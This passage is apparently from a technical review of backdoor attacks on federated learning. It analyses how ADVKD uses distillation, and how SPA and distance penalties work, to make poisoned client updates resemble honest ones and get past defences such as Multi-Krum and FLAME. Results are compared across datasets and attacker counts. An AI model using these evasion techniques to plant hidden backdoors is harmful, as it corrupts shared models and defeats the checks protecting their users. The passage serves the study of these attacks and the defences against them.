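Wang and colleagues looked for this side effect in a small network trained on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. For each of 100 local datasets, they computed one honest update and one backdoored update from the same global model. They then multiplied the two updates' values for each of the model's 1,000 largest parameters and added up the products. A negative total means the updates point more than 90 degrees apart on those parameters. With ordinary poisoning, the totals tended to be negative. In a second test, they averaged the responses of a convolutional layer to images of one class. The responses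 were clearly weaker in the backdoored model than in the original, and parts of the pattern disappeared. Both results fit the explanation, although a parameter's size is only a rough guide to its importance.

### Ordinary backdoored updates in practice

Wang and colleagues also simulated one round of federated learning on CIFAR-10 with 4 malicious clients and 96 honest ones, using ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. They measured the distance between every pair of updates, and the four malicious updates were visibly far from the honest ones in both Euclidean and cosine distance. This confirms that the attack produces outliers, but it does not show whether the false labels cause them, because no control group trained on triggered images with their correct labels.

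Other researchers' results also show that ordinary backdoored updates are easy to filter. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured how often two defences accepted updates from a baseline attack, across three networks and with both IID and non-IID data. Multi-Krum accepted between 0% and 10% of the malicious updates and 43% to 44% of the honest ones. FLAME accepted between 0% and 17% of the malicious updates and 67% to 75% of the honest ones.

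Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, found the same pattern in attack success rates. They tested a single malicious client that took part in about ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, ordinary poisoning had a success rate of 67.0% without a defence, 0.4% under Multi-Krum and 0.3% under FLAME.

### A separate cluster of features

Zhu and colleagues explain the anomaly differently. A trigger is more conspicuous than natural features and looks much the same in every poisoned image, so a network can learn it as a separate task, faster than the main one. The network's features for triggered images then have little in common with its features for any real class. To show this, they fed CIFAR-10 test images to backdoored models and plotted the resulting features with t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions. Under ordinary attacks, triggered images formed a compact cluster, isolated from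 all ten classes.

The claim about speed has good support outside federated learning. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks in turn. In every case the loss fell much faster on backdoored images than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on backdoored images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Two of the nine were clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct. Fast learning therefore does not require a false label, which suggests that the trigger itself contributes to the anomaly.

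The evidence for an isolated cluster is weaker. *Chameleon* (2023) includes a similar plot for ordinary local training, in which poisoned images lie close to "interferers", clean images from the poisoned images' original class. That fits Wang and colleagues' account better, since a cat image with a trigger would still share most of its features with other cat images. The two plots may differ because of the triggers or the stage of training. t-SNE preserves close neighbours better than the distances between groups, so neither plot reliably measures isolation.

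### False labels without an obvious anomaly

Whole updates can differ little even when the gradient on two logits is large. Jebreel and colleagues tested this with label flipping, an attack that changes labels without adding a trigger. One client trained ResNet-18 on its CIFAR-10 images with their original labels, then trained again from the same starting point with all its cat images relabelled as dogs. The researchers compared the two updates after dividing each by the learning rate.

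| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, false labels | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69.19° |
| Output neurons for cat and dog | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other output neurons | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The conflict that the gradient formula predicts is clear in the neurons for cat and dog but barely visible in the whole update, where the output layer accounts for less than a ten-millionth of the squared length. Jebreel and colleagues add that early layers extract features common to many classes and that most parameters in a large network are redundant. In a network with only 22,000 parameters, though, whole updates were enough to separate honest clients from malicious ones. *FL-Defender* (2022) reports that even within the last layer, gradients for classes unrelated to the attack can hide it.

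These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' simulation, which used the same network and dataset but a different attack. Jebreel and colleagues relabelled one class and added no trigger, so the network had no new pattern to learn. The comparison suggests that false labels alone may not explain why the four malicious updates were so far from the rest.

Honest clients' training counteracts plain label flipping more directly than it counteracts a backdoor. If a malicious client relabels unmarked images of cats, honest clients still train on such images with the correct labels. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), malicious clients that relabelled 64% of all the training images of circles achieved a success rate of only 12.6% after 50 rounds. When they relabelled all of them, the rate reached 80% by the seventh round. Honest clients have no triggered images, so their training counteracts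 a backdoor only through the parameters that triggered and ordinary images share. This may be why *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) describes label flipping as more obvious than a backdoor in a model's behaviour on normal data, even though label flipping can change a large update very little.

Some attacks use false labels and still pass the filters. Zhuang and colleagues exchanged layers between a clean and a backdoored copy of a five-layer network and found that the backdoor depended on just one layer. Their attack trains on false labels but confines the malicious changes to a few such layers, and the two defences accepted 68% to 100% of its updates. A3FL, which Zhu and colleagues used for comparison, also trains on false labels but optimises the trigger. On CIFAR-10 its success rate was 96.0% under Multi-Krum and 98.6%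 under FLAME. A possible reason, based on the gradient formula, is that training on the false label changes the model less if the trigger already raises the target class's probability.

### Honest clients that stand out

Honest clients can also push the score for "cat" down. The gradient on the cat logit is positive for every image with another label, so a client that has no cats lowers that logit throughout its training. Each image has a small effect, but the effect can accumulate over thousands of images. For example, if a correctly labelled dog produces logits of 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for truck, the gradient for cat is +0.047, a twentieth of what the false label produced.

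Jebreel and colleagues tested an extreme case in which each client held images of only one handwritten digit. Four of the ten clients with 7s relabelled them as 1s. In the output neurons for the two digits, the attackers' updates formed a group very close to the updates of honest clients with 1s. On CIFAR-10, with milder skew, malicious updates were very hard to tell from honest ones using the whole update or even just the output layer. The neurons for the two affected classes separated them more clearly.

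Wang and colleagues' simulation also contained some honest outliers, and defences can mistake such clients for attackers:

- In Zhuang and colleagues' tests of the baseline attack on VGG19, another image classifier, moving from IID to non-IID data raised the share of malicious updates that Multi-Krum accepted from 0.5% to 10.1%. For FLAME the share rose from 0% to 16.6%.
- *FedSurrogate* reports that the nearest comparably effective defence wrongly flagged 31% to 32% of honest clients on non-IID data, compared with under 10% for its own method.
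- In *AntiFLipper* (2025), a rule based on clients' raw accuracy excluded an average of 18.3 out of 20 honest clients when their data were severely skewed and nobody attacked. The paper's own defence excluded none.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* shows how this affects the global model. With 20 honest clients, no attackers and an unbalanced set of handwritten digits, Krum's accuracy fell from 98.0% on IID data to 89.9% on non-IID data. The coordinate-wise median's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 80.4%, while plain averaging stayed at 98.8%. The paper illustrates the cause with a simple example in which no single honest client is representative of the whole. If about half the clients send +1 and the others send −1, the correct average is close to 0, but both Krum and the median return +1 or −1.

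### Scaling and the amount of poisoned data

An attacker's other choices also affect how unusual an update is. Nguyen and colleagues, who designed FLAME, attribute large differences in angle to a high share of poisoned data or many passes over it during local training. Scaling an update changes only its length. *AntiFLipper* points out that label flipping without scaling can produce updates of ordinary length.

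The effect of the poisoned share follows from the gradient formula. Suppose a malicious client adds the trigger and the false label to a share $r$ of its cats and labels the rest correctly. If all of them start with the logits in the first example, the average gradient on the cat logit is

$$0.936 - (1-r) = r - 0.064$$

At a share of 2%, the average is −0.044, so the client still raises the cat logit, though less than an honest client would. At 20%, the average is +0.136, so the client lowers the logit. These figures apply only to the first step of training, before the network learns to tell triggered cats from unmarked ones, but they show that false labels do not always reverse the average direction of training.

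*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) reports that when an attacker suppresses one anomaly in an update while keeping the backdoor effective, evidence of the attack can reappear elsewhere, for example in how the client's updates change over time.

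## How distillation makes a malicious update resemble an honest one

In ADVKD, the malicious client still plants a backdoor by training on triggered images with false labels, but a distillation term penalises its model for moving away from the global model's outputs. This limits how much the false labels change the rest of the model. Giving the term more weight limits how far the false labels can lower the true class's score, but also tends to weaken the backdoor.

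### The global model as teacher

Wang and colleagues use the global model as the teacher because a malicious client has only a small share of the data and so has no better teacher. They take the idea from *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019).

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a teacher needs to be accurate. They trained MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. It reached 68.4% accuracy without a teacher, 71.1% with a fully trained one, and 70.7% with one that had passed through the training data only once and classified just 15.5% of test images correctly. Networks also improved when they learned from previously trained copies of themselves. ResNet-18, for example, gained 1.23 percentage points this way and 1.19 from a larger teacher.

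The researchers concluded that much of the benefit comes from regularisation, meaning that soft targets stop a model from fitting its hard labels too closely. They wanted this effect because it improves accuracy on new images, but an attacker can use it to stop a model from fitting false labels too closely.

In ADVKD, the student starts with the teacher's parameters, so the two models are identical before local training. The client records the global model's outputs for its images before adding any triggers. A photograph of a cat therefore keeps the soft target of an ordinary cat even after the attacker stamps a trigger on it and relabels it "dog".

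### What the two terms pull towards

The client then minimises a loss of the same form as in ordinary distillation, with $a$ as the weight on the soft targets:

$$L = (1-a)\,L_{\text{CE}} + a\,L_{\text{KD}}$$

The cross-entropy term $L_{\text{CE}}$ pulls the student towards the labels, and the distillation term $L_{\text{KD}}$ pulls it towards the global model's soft targets. The label and the soft target largely agree for a cat image without the trigger, but they conflict for one with the trigger, because its label is "dog" and its soft target is mostly "cat".

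At a temperature of 1 the outcome of this conflict is easy to calculate. Yuan and colleagues show that the combined loss is then equivalent to ordinary cross-entropy with a blended label:

$$m_i = (1-a)\,y_i + a\,t_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the hard label and $t_i$ is the teacher's probability for class $i$. The gradient on each logit is $p_i - m_i$, the earlier formula with the blend $m_i$ in place of the label $y_i$. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the blend.

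The global model gives the cat photograph from the previous section probabilities of 0.936 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.017 for truck. The attacker adds a trigger that does not yet affect the output and changes the label to "dog".

| Weight $a$ | Cat, at the lowest loss | Dog, at the lowest loss | Truck, at the lowest loss | Gradient on the cat logit at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false label only) | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.936 |
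| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.01 | +0.655 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.01 | +0.468 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | +0.281 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 | +0.094 |

With the false label alone, training keeps widening the gap between the dog and cat logits. At $a = 0.5$, the gap stops growing once the dog logit is about 0.1 above the cat logit. That is just enough for the trigger to work, and the "cat" score falls much less than it does with the false label alone. At $a = 0.7$, the loss is lowest while "cat" is still the more likely answer, so the trigger fails.

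The two classes tie when $a\,t_{\text{cat}} = (1-a) + a\,t_{\text{dog}}$, which gives

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + t_{\text{cat}} - t_{\text{dog}}} = \frac{1}{1.889} \approx 0.53$$

The break-even point depends on how confident the teacher is. It would be 0.5 if the global model gave "cat" a probability of 1, and 0.77 if it gave "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3. An accurate, confident global model therefore resists the backdoor more strongly as the teacher.

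Wang and colleagues nevertheless report successful attacks at $a = 0.7$, without stating a temperature. The example shows the direction of the trade-off but does not predict their results. A different temperature would raise or lower the break-even point, depending on whether the loss includes the factor $T^2$. The calculation also considers only one image and assumes that training reaches the lowest loss, whereas a real client trains one set of parameters on many images for a few passes. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that a student's predictions can differ greatly from its teacher's even when the student has the capacity to match them perfectly.

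Before training, student and teacher give the same output, so the distillation term is at its minimum and has no gradient. The client's first step is therefore the ordinary poisoning step multiplied by $1-a$, which makes it shorter but leaves its direction unchanged. Distillation can change the direction of the update only in later steps, after the student's output has moved away from the soft targets. If an earlier round has already planted part of the backdoor, the distillation term has a gradient from the first step, because the global model's output for a triggered cat then differs from the soft target recorded without the trigger.

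### Two kinds of soft target

Wang and colleagues propose two variants. ADVKD-REG (REG stands for regularisation) leaves the soft targets unchanged, as in the example above. It restrains the model more than the other variant does, and they acknowledge that it can weaken the backdoor so much that the attack fails.

ADVKD-ENH, for enhancement, changes the soft targets of triggered images. It raises the target class's score to at least that of the true class and leaves the other scores as the global model produced them. Both terms of the loss then favour the backdoor, whatever their weights, but the soft target for a triggered image of a cat still includes the global model's score for "cat".

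Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker raises the dog logit in the soft target from 1 to 5 and leaves cat at 4 and truck at 0. The soft target becomes 27% cat, 73% dog and less than 1% truck. This resembles the mixed labels of mixup and cutmix, which Wang and colleagues had contrasted with the attacker's hard label. Blending it with the false label at $a = 0.7$ gives 19% cat and 81% dog, so a model that matches this target predicts dog by a wide margin. However, the initial gradient on the cat logit is +0.749, much closer to the +0.936 of ordinary poisoning than to the +0.281 of ADVKD-REG.

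ADVKD-ENH therefore strengthens the backdoor but makes the malicious update resemble an honest one less closely. Wang and colleagues warn that a badly chosen change to the soft targets would turn the method back into ordinary training on false labels. In their experiments, neither variant was better on every dataset.

The idea of editing the soft targets also comes from Yuan and colleagues, who replaced the teacher with a fixed distribution that gives the correct class at least 90% of the probability and divides the rest equally among the other classes, so every image of a cat has the same target. ADVKD-ENH instead starts from the global model's scores for each image, so a cat that looks somewhat like a dog keeps a different target from one that looks somewhat like a truck.

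### Honest clients distil from the same teacher

Honest clients with non-IID data also distil from the global model, because a client with few kinds of image tends to forget the others during local training. *Local-Global Knowledge Distillation in Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method called FedGKD. Each client adds a penalty to its usual loss, equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the global model's outputs and the local model's, averaged over the client's images. The full method uses an average of several recent global models as the teacher, but Yao and colleagues found that the latest one alone worked well.

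This is the ADVKD-REG loss with correct labels, apart from how the terms are weighted. On strongly skewed CIFAR-10 data, FedGKD raised the global model's accuracy after 100 rounds from 40.0% to 66.0%.

*Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) applies distillation only to the classes other than the labelled one. For a photograph of a cat, the client learns "cat" from the label alone, and learns only the relative scores of dog, truck and the other classes from the global model. This prevents the label and the global model from conflicting over the labelled class, while preserving the global model's knowledge of the others.

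Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why this should make updates point in more similar directions. They assume that the gradients for different classes are equally long and at right angles to one another, and they treat preserved knowledge as extra training on the classes a client lacks. Suppose there are four classes, and one client has only cats while another has only dogs. Without the extra training, the two clients' gradients have a cosine similarity of 0. If each client gives each of its three missing classes a third of the weight of its own class, the similarity rises to 0.67.

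Honest clients face a trade-off similar to the attacker's. *Federated Distillation* (2024), a survey, notes that correcting local models towards the global one suppresses drift but also limits how well they can fit their own data. An honest client therefore learns less from unusual images, and a malicious client learns less of the backdoor. The server sees only the finished updates, not how clients trained them, and even if it could see that a client had used distillation, that would not prove the client was malicious.

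### From outputs to internal features

Zhu and colleagues apply a related idea to a model's internal features, from which its final layer computes the class scores. They attribute the anomaly of ordinary backdoors to a separate cluster of features. Their method, SPA, therefore trains the model to give triggered images features like those of genuine images from the target class, rather than to attach a false label to them. The existing final layer then assigns the triggered images to that class.

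A second loss term limits the damage to the model's other behaviour. The client freezes a copy of the global model as a teacher and penalises the backdoored model if its features for trigger-free images differ from the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues call this "distillation-like" because the student matches the teacher's features rather than its class probabilities. They found that removing the term weakened the backdoor and lowered ordinary accuracy. In their explanation, training without the term distorts the features of the target class, which the triggered images are supposed to imitate.

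The features of a triggered cat image only need to fall among those of genuine dog images, not match those of a particular dog. SPA therefore uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both groups of features onto many random lines and compares how each group is spread along them. If two triggered images lie at 1 and 3 on one of these lines, and two genuine dog images also lie at 1 and 3, the distance between the groups on that line is zero. A measure that compared the images in fixed pairs could pair 1 with 3 and 3 with 1, which would give a distance of 2 for each pair.

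In ADVKD-REG, the soft targets also apply to triggered images, where they directly oppose the backdoor. SPA's teacher applies only to trigger-free images, so a model could in principle satisfy both the distillation and backdoor terms completely. In practice, both terms depend on the same parameters, and a fixed pixel pattern is hard to disguise as a natural feature of another class. Zhu and colleagues accept that feature alignment alone weakens the backdoor, so they adapt the trigger to weaknesses the global model already has. SPA also needs some images of the target class to imitate, which a client with very skewed data may lack.

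*Rethinking Client Drift in Federated Learning* (2023) also distils both outputs and features from the global model, but in honest training. It reports that local logits move further from the global model's as clients make more passes over their data, and concludes that keeping local and global logits consistent benefits both local training and aggregation.

### Penalising distance directly

The penalty that Bagdasaryan and colleagues proposed for getting past a detector acts directly on whatever the defence measures. In the notation used here, the loss of their method, constrain-and-scale, is

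$$L = (1-a)\,L_{\text{class}} + a\,L_{\text{ano}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ covers both the main task and the backdoor. $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how anomalous the model would look to the server, for example its distance from the global model, or 1 minus its cosine similarity to that model. In word-prediction tests with the cosine version, the method kept the similarity high and achieved higher backdoor accuracy than training without the penalty and then scaling the update to fit. A stricter alternative, projected gradient descent (PGD), periodically moves the parameters back onto a sphere around the previous global model.

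Staying near the global model helps an attacker even against defences that compare clients with one another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates in their word-prediction task were almost at right angles to one another. Two such updates of length 1 are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart. A malicious update of length 0.2, at right angles to both, is 1.02 from each. It is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so Krum gives it a better score. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that Krum becomes more likely to select models near the global one as training converges.

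The same holds for the cosine distance between whole models, which FLAME uses. Suppose the global parameters have length 10 and are at right angles to all the updates in this example. The cosine distance is then 0.0099 between the two honest models and 0.0052 between the malicious model and either of them. However, the attacker has less influence, because an update of length 0.2 moves the global model only a fifth as far as one of length 1 when the updates are averaged.

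This geometry suggests one way ADVKD may work, since its first step is a shortened version of the ordinary one. Shortening cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not change an update's angle to other updates, and Wang and colleagues found that ADVKD reduced the cosine distance between updates as well as the Euclidean distance.

Zhu and colleagues object that strict limits on parameter distance inherently restrict the backdoor. A direct penalty applies to every parameter change, including those that the backdoor needs and that would not affect the model's output on ordinary images. Distillation penalises only parameter changes that affect the outputs or features the teacher supervises. The attacker also does not need to know which measure the server uses, but loses direct control over that measure.

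| Method | What it holds near the global model | What plants the backdoor | Main cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVKD-REG | Outputs on all local images, triggered or not | False labels | The teacher opposes the backdoor |
| ADVKD-ENH | Outputs, except the target class on triggered images | False labels and raised target scores | The update changes more |
| SPA | Features on trigger-free images | Similarity to target-class features | Fixed triggers are hard to align, and the client needs target-class images |
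| Direct penalty | Parameters, or another measure the server uses | False labels | The penalty also limits changes the backdoor needs |

Tests by Yao and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of restraint. They compared FedGKD, which matches the global model's outputs, with FedProx, which penalises the distance between a client's parameters and the global ones. On the skewed CIFAR-10 data, the global models were about equally accurate, at 66.0% with FedGKD and 64.1% with FedProx, but the local model they examined was 44.7% accurate with FedGKD and 32.1% with FedProx. Matching outputs apparently preserved more of the global model's behaviour during local training. These clients were honest, however, and accuracy does not measure how close the parameters stayed to the global ones.

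### Matching behaviour and matching parameters

Distillation compares how two models respond to the same inputs. Krum, norm clipping and FLAME's filter compare the models' parameters without running the models on any images. ADVKD can therefore get past these defences only if models that behave similarly also have similar parameters.

*Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) proves that if a model's outputs change at most $L$ times as fast as its parameters, the distance between two models' outputs is at most $L$ times the distance between their parameters. Models with close parameters therefore have close outputs. ADVKD depends on the converse, that models with close outputs have close parameters. The same paper points out that this can fail, because swapping neurons within a hidden layer can change the parameters drastically without changing any output.

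For example, take a network with one input $x$, two hidden neurons and the output

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\,x) + 5\max(0,\,3x)$$

The neurons have incoming weights of 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of 2 and 5. Swapping them gives incoming weights of 3 and 1 and outgoing weights of 5 and 2. The output is the same for every $x$, but the parameters have moved a distance of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. A distillation loss would be zero, but a server that measured parameter distance would detect a large change.

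Local training is unlikely to produce such a swap. The student starts at the teacher's parameters and moves in small steps, each following the gradient of its loss. A parameter that affects none of the training outputs has no gradient, so it stays where it was unless another rule, such as a general penalty on large weights, moves it. A parameter that does affect those outputs meets resistance as soon as it changes them. For small changes at a temperature of 1, and ignoring interactions between parameters, the penalty from distillation is approximately

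$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in parameter $i$, and the Fisher information $F_i$ measures how strongly that parameter affects the outputs on the chosen inputs. Distillation behaves like a penalty on parameter distance that weights some parameters more heavily than others. Elastic weight consolidation, an established method for reducing forgetting, applies a penalty of this form directly.

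Because distillation weights each parameter's change by $F_i$, a low penalty does not guarantee a small update. Suppose one parameter has an $F_i$ of 4 and another has an $F_i$ of 0.01. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the penalty, while moving the second by 1.0 adds only 0.005. The second change is ten times as large, so a norm threshold is much more likely to catch it, yet distillation penalises it less. If a backdoor can use parameters that barely affect the model's outputs on the supervised images, the update may be large even though those outputs hardly change.

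Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, compared the distance between networks' parameters with the distance between their outputs. They trained the same network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from three random starting points. All three runs learned the training images perfectly and reached about 50% accuracy on new ones, but their parameters started far apart and moved even further apart. Within a single run, larger changes in the parameters between successive passes over the data went with smaller changes in the outputs for most of training. Measured from the starting point, the two distances rose together, although their ratio changed over time.

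The last comparison is the closest to federated learning, where every client starts from the same model and the server measures how far each has moved from it. It suggests that a client whose model still behaves like the starting model will usually have fairly similar parameters too. But Benjamin and colleagues trained networks from random initial parameters, whereas a client usually starts from a model that has already learned much of the task.

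Lee and colleagues recorded which class each neuron responded to most strongly in federated training, then counted how many neurons in a layer still responded most strongly to the same class after local training. On very skewed CIFAR-10 data, 60% of neurons in one layer and 51% in another did so after ordinary training, compared with 76% and 73% with distillation. On IID data, distillation made almost no difference. This suggests that matching outputs can keep a network's internal organisation more stable when the local data would otherwise disrupt it.

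They also found that distillation kept local parameters closer to the global ones, but their explanation applies only partly to an attack. They argue that distillation makes the global model perform more evenly across classes, so each client has less far to move from it. That benefit arises because all the clients distil over many rounds. A lone attacker receives the same global model as everyone else, and its own distillation can restrain only its own training.

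Yao and colleagues prove that FedGKD converges by assuming that each client finishes training at a point where the gradient of its ordinary loss roughly balances a pull back towards the global parameters. This treats a penalty on outputs as if it were a penalty on parameters. The assumption may be reasonable for an honest client, but a malicious one adds a task that the global model has never performed, and the proof does not bound how far the parameters must move to learn it.

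## What the experiments show

ADVKD got malicious updates past both defences that Wang and colleagues tested, but its success depended on the dataset, the variant and the number of attackers. Zhu and colleagues later tested SPA under harder conditions, with a single attacker that took part in only a few rounds, and SPA almost always succeeded. In the same tests, an attack that uses no distillation did almost as well.

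### The ADVKD tests

Wang and colleagues used three sets of small images with ten classes each: two greyscale sets, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and EMNIST, and CIFAR-10. They trained a network with two convolutional layers on the greyscale sets and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They divided each dataset among 100 clients with a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.5, and 12 clients took part in each round. On the greyscale sets, the attack began in round 10, when the model was close to converging. On CIFAR-10, it began from a pre-trained model.

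The researchers added each ADVKD variant to the two baseline attacks, ordinary poisoning by one malicious client and DBA with four. They attacked in every round to show differences sooner, so the four DBA attackers supplied a third of all updates. If a server picked 12 of 100 clients at random, all four would appear together in only about one round in 7,900.

Without a defence, the ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 reached final success rates of about 80% with one attacker and 90% with four. ADVKD-ENH, the variant that edits the soft targets, raised these to 95% and 98%. On the greyscale datasets, both baselines were already close to 100%, and ADVKD-ENH matched them. ADVKD-REG, which leaves the soft targets unchanged, always did worse on these datasets, and its success rate fell as the weight on the soft targets increased. None of the attacks noticeably reduced clean accuracy.

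### Results under Multi-Krum

The server used Multi-Krum, configured for four malicious updates, and averaged the eight updates with the lowest scores. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum never selected the ordinary single attacker, whose success rate stayed close to zero. Adding ADVKD with a weight of 0.3 made no difference. With larger weights, Multi-Krum selected both variants, ADVKD-REG and ADVKD-ENH, more often. At 0.7 it selected ADVKD-REG more often than ADVKD-ENH, but ADVKD-REG still had the lower success rate because its backdoor was weaker.

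These selection counts are the best evidence that distillation disguises malicious updates, because the filter accepted them more often as the weight on the teacher increased, while the filter and the number of attackers stayed the same. In another test that fits this explanation, stronger editing of ADVKD-ENH's soft targets moved malicious updates further from honest ones, and Multi-Krum selected them less often.

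The results with four attackers are less consistent:

| Dataset | Defence | DBA alone | With ADVKD-REG | With ADVKD-ENH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Multi-Krum | High | High | High |
| EMNIST | Multi-Krum | Near 0% | High, but only at a weight of 0.7 | Near 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | Below the 90% without a defence | 60% to 80% | Almost 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FLAME | Low | Near 100%, lower at large weights | Near 100% |
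| EMNIST | FLAME | Failed | 80% and 98% at weights of 0.5 and 0.7 | Failed |
| CIFAR-10 | FLAME | About 80% | 70% to 85% | About 92% |

On Fashion-MNIST, four attackers got past Multi-Krum without any distillation. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues describe ADVKD-REG's 60% to 80% success rate as no better than that of DBA alone, so DBA must already have had considerable success. On EMNIST, only ADVKD-REG got through, and raising its weight to 0.9 weakened the backdoor so much that the attack failed again. The researchers suggest that with simpler data and a simpler model, malicious updates lie relatively further from honest ones, so the attacker needs the stronger restraint.

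Multi-Krum's settings also make it easier for four attackers to get an update accepted than for one. The rule keeps eight of 12 updates. A lone attacker faces 11 honest clients, so its update is kept only if it scores better than at least four of theirs. Four attackers face only eight honest clients, so at least one malicious update is kept whenever the best of the four scores better than the worst honest one. An update's score also depends on the six updates nearest to it, and for a malicious update, up to three of these can come from fellow attackers. The single-attacker results are therefore the more demanding test of whether an update looks honest. A lone attacker passed only with ADVKD-REG at weights of 0.5 or 0.7 on Fashion-MNIST, and never on EMNIST.

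### Results under FLAME

FLAME stopped lone attackers more reliably. With or without ADVKD, their success rate never exceeded about 30% on CIFAR-10 or 28% on Fashion-MNIST, and it stayed close to zero on EMNIST.

With four attackers on CIFAR-10, ADVKD-ENH raised the success rate under FLAME from about 80% to 92%. It also raised the rate from 90% to 98% without a defence, where there was no filter to pass, so most of the gain under FLAME could come from a stronger backdoor rather than better disguise. The noise that FLAME adds made the success rate on CIFAR-10 unstable, so Wang and colleagues smoothed the curves with a rolling average.

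The results on the greyscale datasets are clearer. On Fashion-MNIST, DBA alone did poorly against FLAME, while both variants had success rates close to 100% in most settings. On EMNIST, ADVKD-REG succeeded where DBA alone and ADVKD-ENH failed. Without a defence, ADVKD-REG had a lower success rate than the ordinary attack on both datasets, so a stronger backdoor cannot explain its success.

### Distance, direction and activations

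Wang and colleagues also examined the updates directly in a repeat of their simulated CIFAR-10 round, this time using ADVKD-ENH at a weight of 0.7. The malicious updates were now closer to the honest ones in Euclidean distance than some honest outliers were to the rest. Their cosine distances also became similar to those between honest clients. A filter like Multi-Krum discards a fixed number of updates in every round, so malicious updates can pass it when some honest ones are more unusual.

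The comparison covers one round and one variant, and the researchers present it as heat maps without summary statistics. It also uses CIFAR-10, where DBA alone had considerable success against both defences. A similar map for EMNIST, where ADVKD-ENH failed, would have shown whether distance separates successful attacks from unsuccessful ones.

The test of update direction used EMNIST and was better controlled, because it paired each backdoored update with an honest one trained on the same data. Ordinary poisoned updates tended to point against the honest ones on the model's largest parameters. ADVKD-ENH reduced this conflict, and most ADVKD-REG updates pointed in broadly the same direction as the honest ones. Counting only whether each pair of values had the same sign gave the same pattern. Shrinking an update doesn't change any of its signs, so ADVKD must do more than make the update smaller.

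This ordering fits the results on EMNIST, where only ADVKD-REG got past the defences, and only with four attackers. A lone attacker using ADVKD-REG failed, so matching honest training on the largest parameters was not enough by itself.

Both ADVKD variants left a convolutional layer's responses close to those of the original model, while ordinary poisoning weakened them. This supports the idea that the teacher protects features used for ordinary classification. But a server that compares parameters does not measure those responses, so the result does little to show whether it would detect the attack.

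### One attacker or four

The gap between one and four attackers in these tests is larger than most of the gains from distillation. Under FLAME on CIFAR-10, a single attacker reached at most 30%, while four attackers using DBA reached about 80% without distillation.

The paired runs by Lian and colleagues separate the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and no defence, moving from one attacker to four raised the success rate by 35.5 percentage points by the end of the attack. Splitting the trigger among the four then lowered it by 0.6 points. After another 100 rounds with only honest clients, the increase from extra attackers was 36.0 points and the decrease from splitting was 9.6 points.

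The experiments also partly reproduced the setting in which DBA first showed an advantage, where attackers submit enlarged updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger retained 8.5 points more success than a single attack, as the original work had suggested. But four attackers with the full trigger retained 22.8 points more than the single attack, and one attacker that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of those four.

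Splitting did not help updates past the filters either. The four attackers in this test were among 100 clients, of which the server picked ten at random in each round:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Malicious updates accepted, full trigger | Malicious updates accepted, split trigger | Success rate, full trigger | Success rate, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5.2% | 3.6% | 9.4% | 3.0% |
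| FLAME | 21.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% | 8.8% |

The split attack's 8.8% under FLAME is far below the roughly 80% that Wang and colleagues measured for DBA. One likely reason is how often the attackers participate. Four attackers among 100 clients supply 4% of updates on average under random selection, but a third when all four join every 12-client round. Wang and colleagues credited DBA's better results partly to stealthier updates, but the acceptance rates that Lian and colleagues found do not support that explanation.

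Lian and colleagues did not test ADVKD, and their finding affects only some ADVKD results. The tests of DBA with and without distillation used the same number of attackers and the same trigger, so the confound does not affect that comparison. It does affect comparisons between the single-attacker and four-attacker tests, and any claim that ADVKD by itself defeats FLAME. On CIFAR-10 under FLAME, moving from a single ordinary attacker to DBA added at least 50 points, while adding ADVKD-ENH to DBA added about 12.

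### SPA with one attacker and few chances

Zhu and colleagues gave the attacker much less opportunity. One client in 100 was malicious, the server picked ten clients at random in each round, and the attack lasted from round 2,000 to round 2,100 of training, so the attacker took part about ten times. In ADVKD's four-attacker tests, the server received an average of four malicious updates per round. Zhu and colleagues also used somewhat less skewed data, with a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 1.

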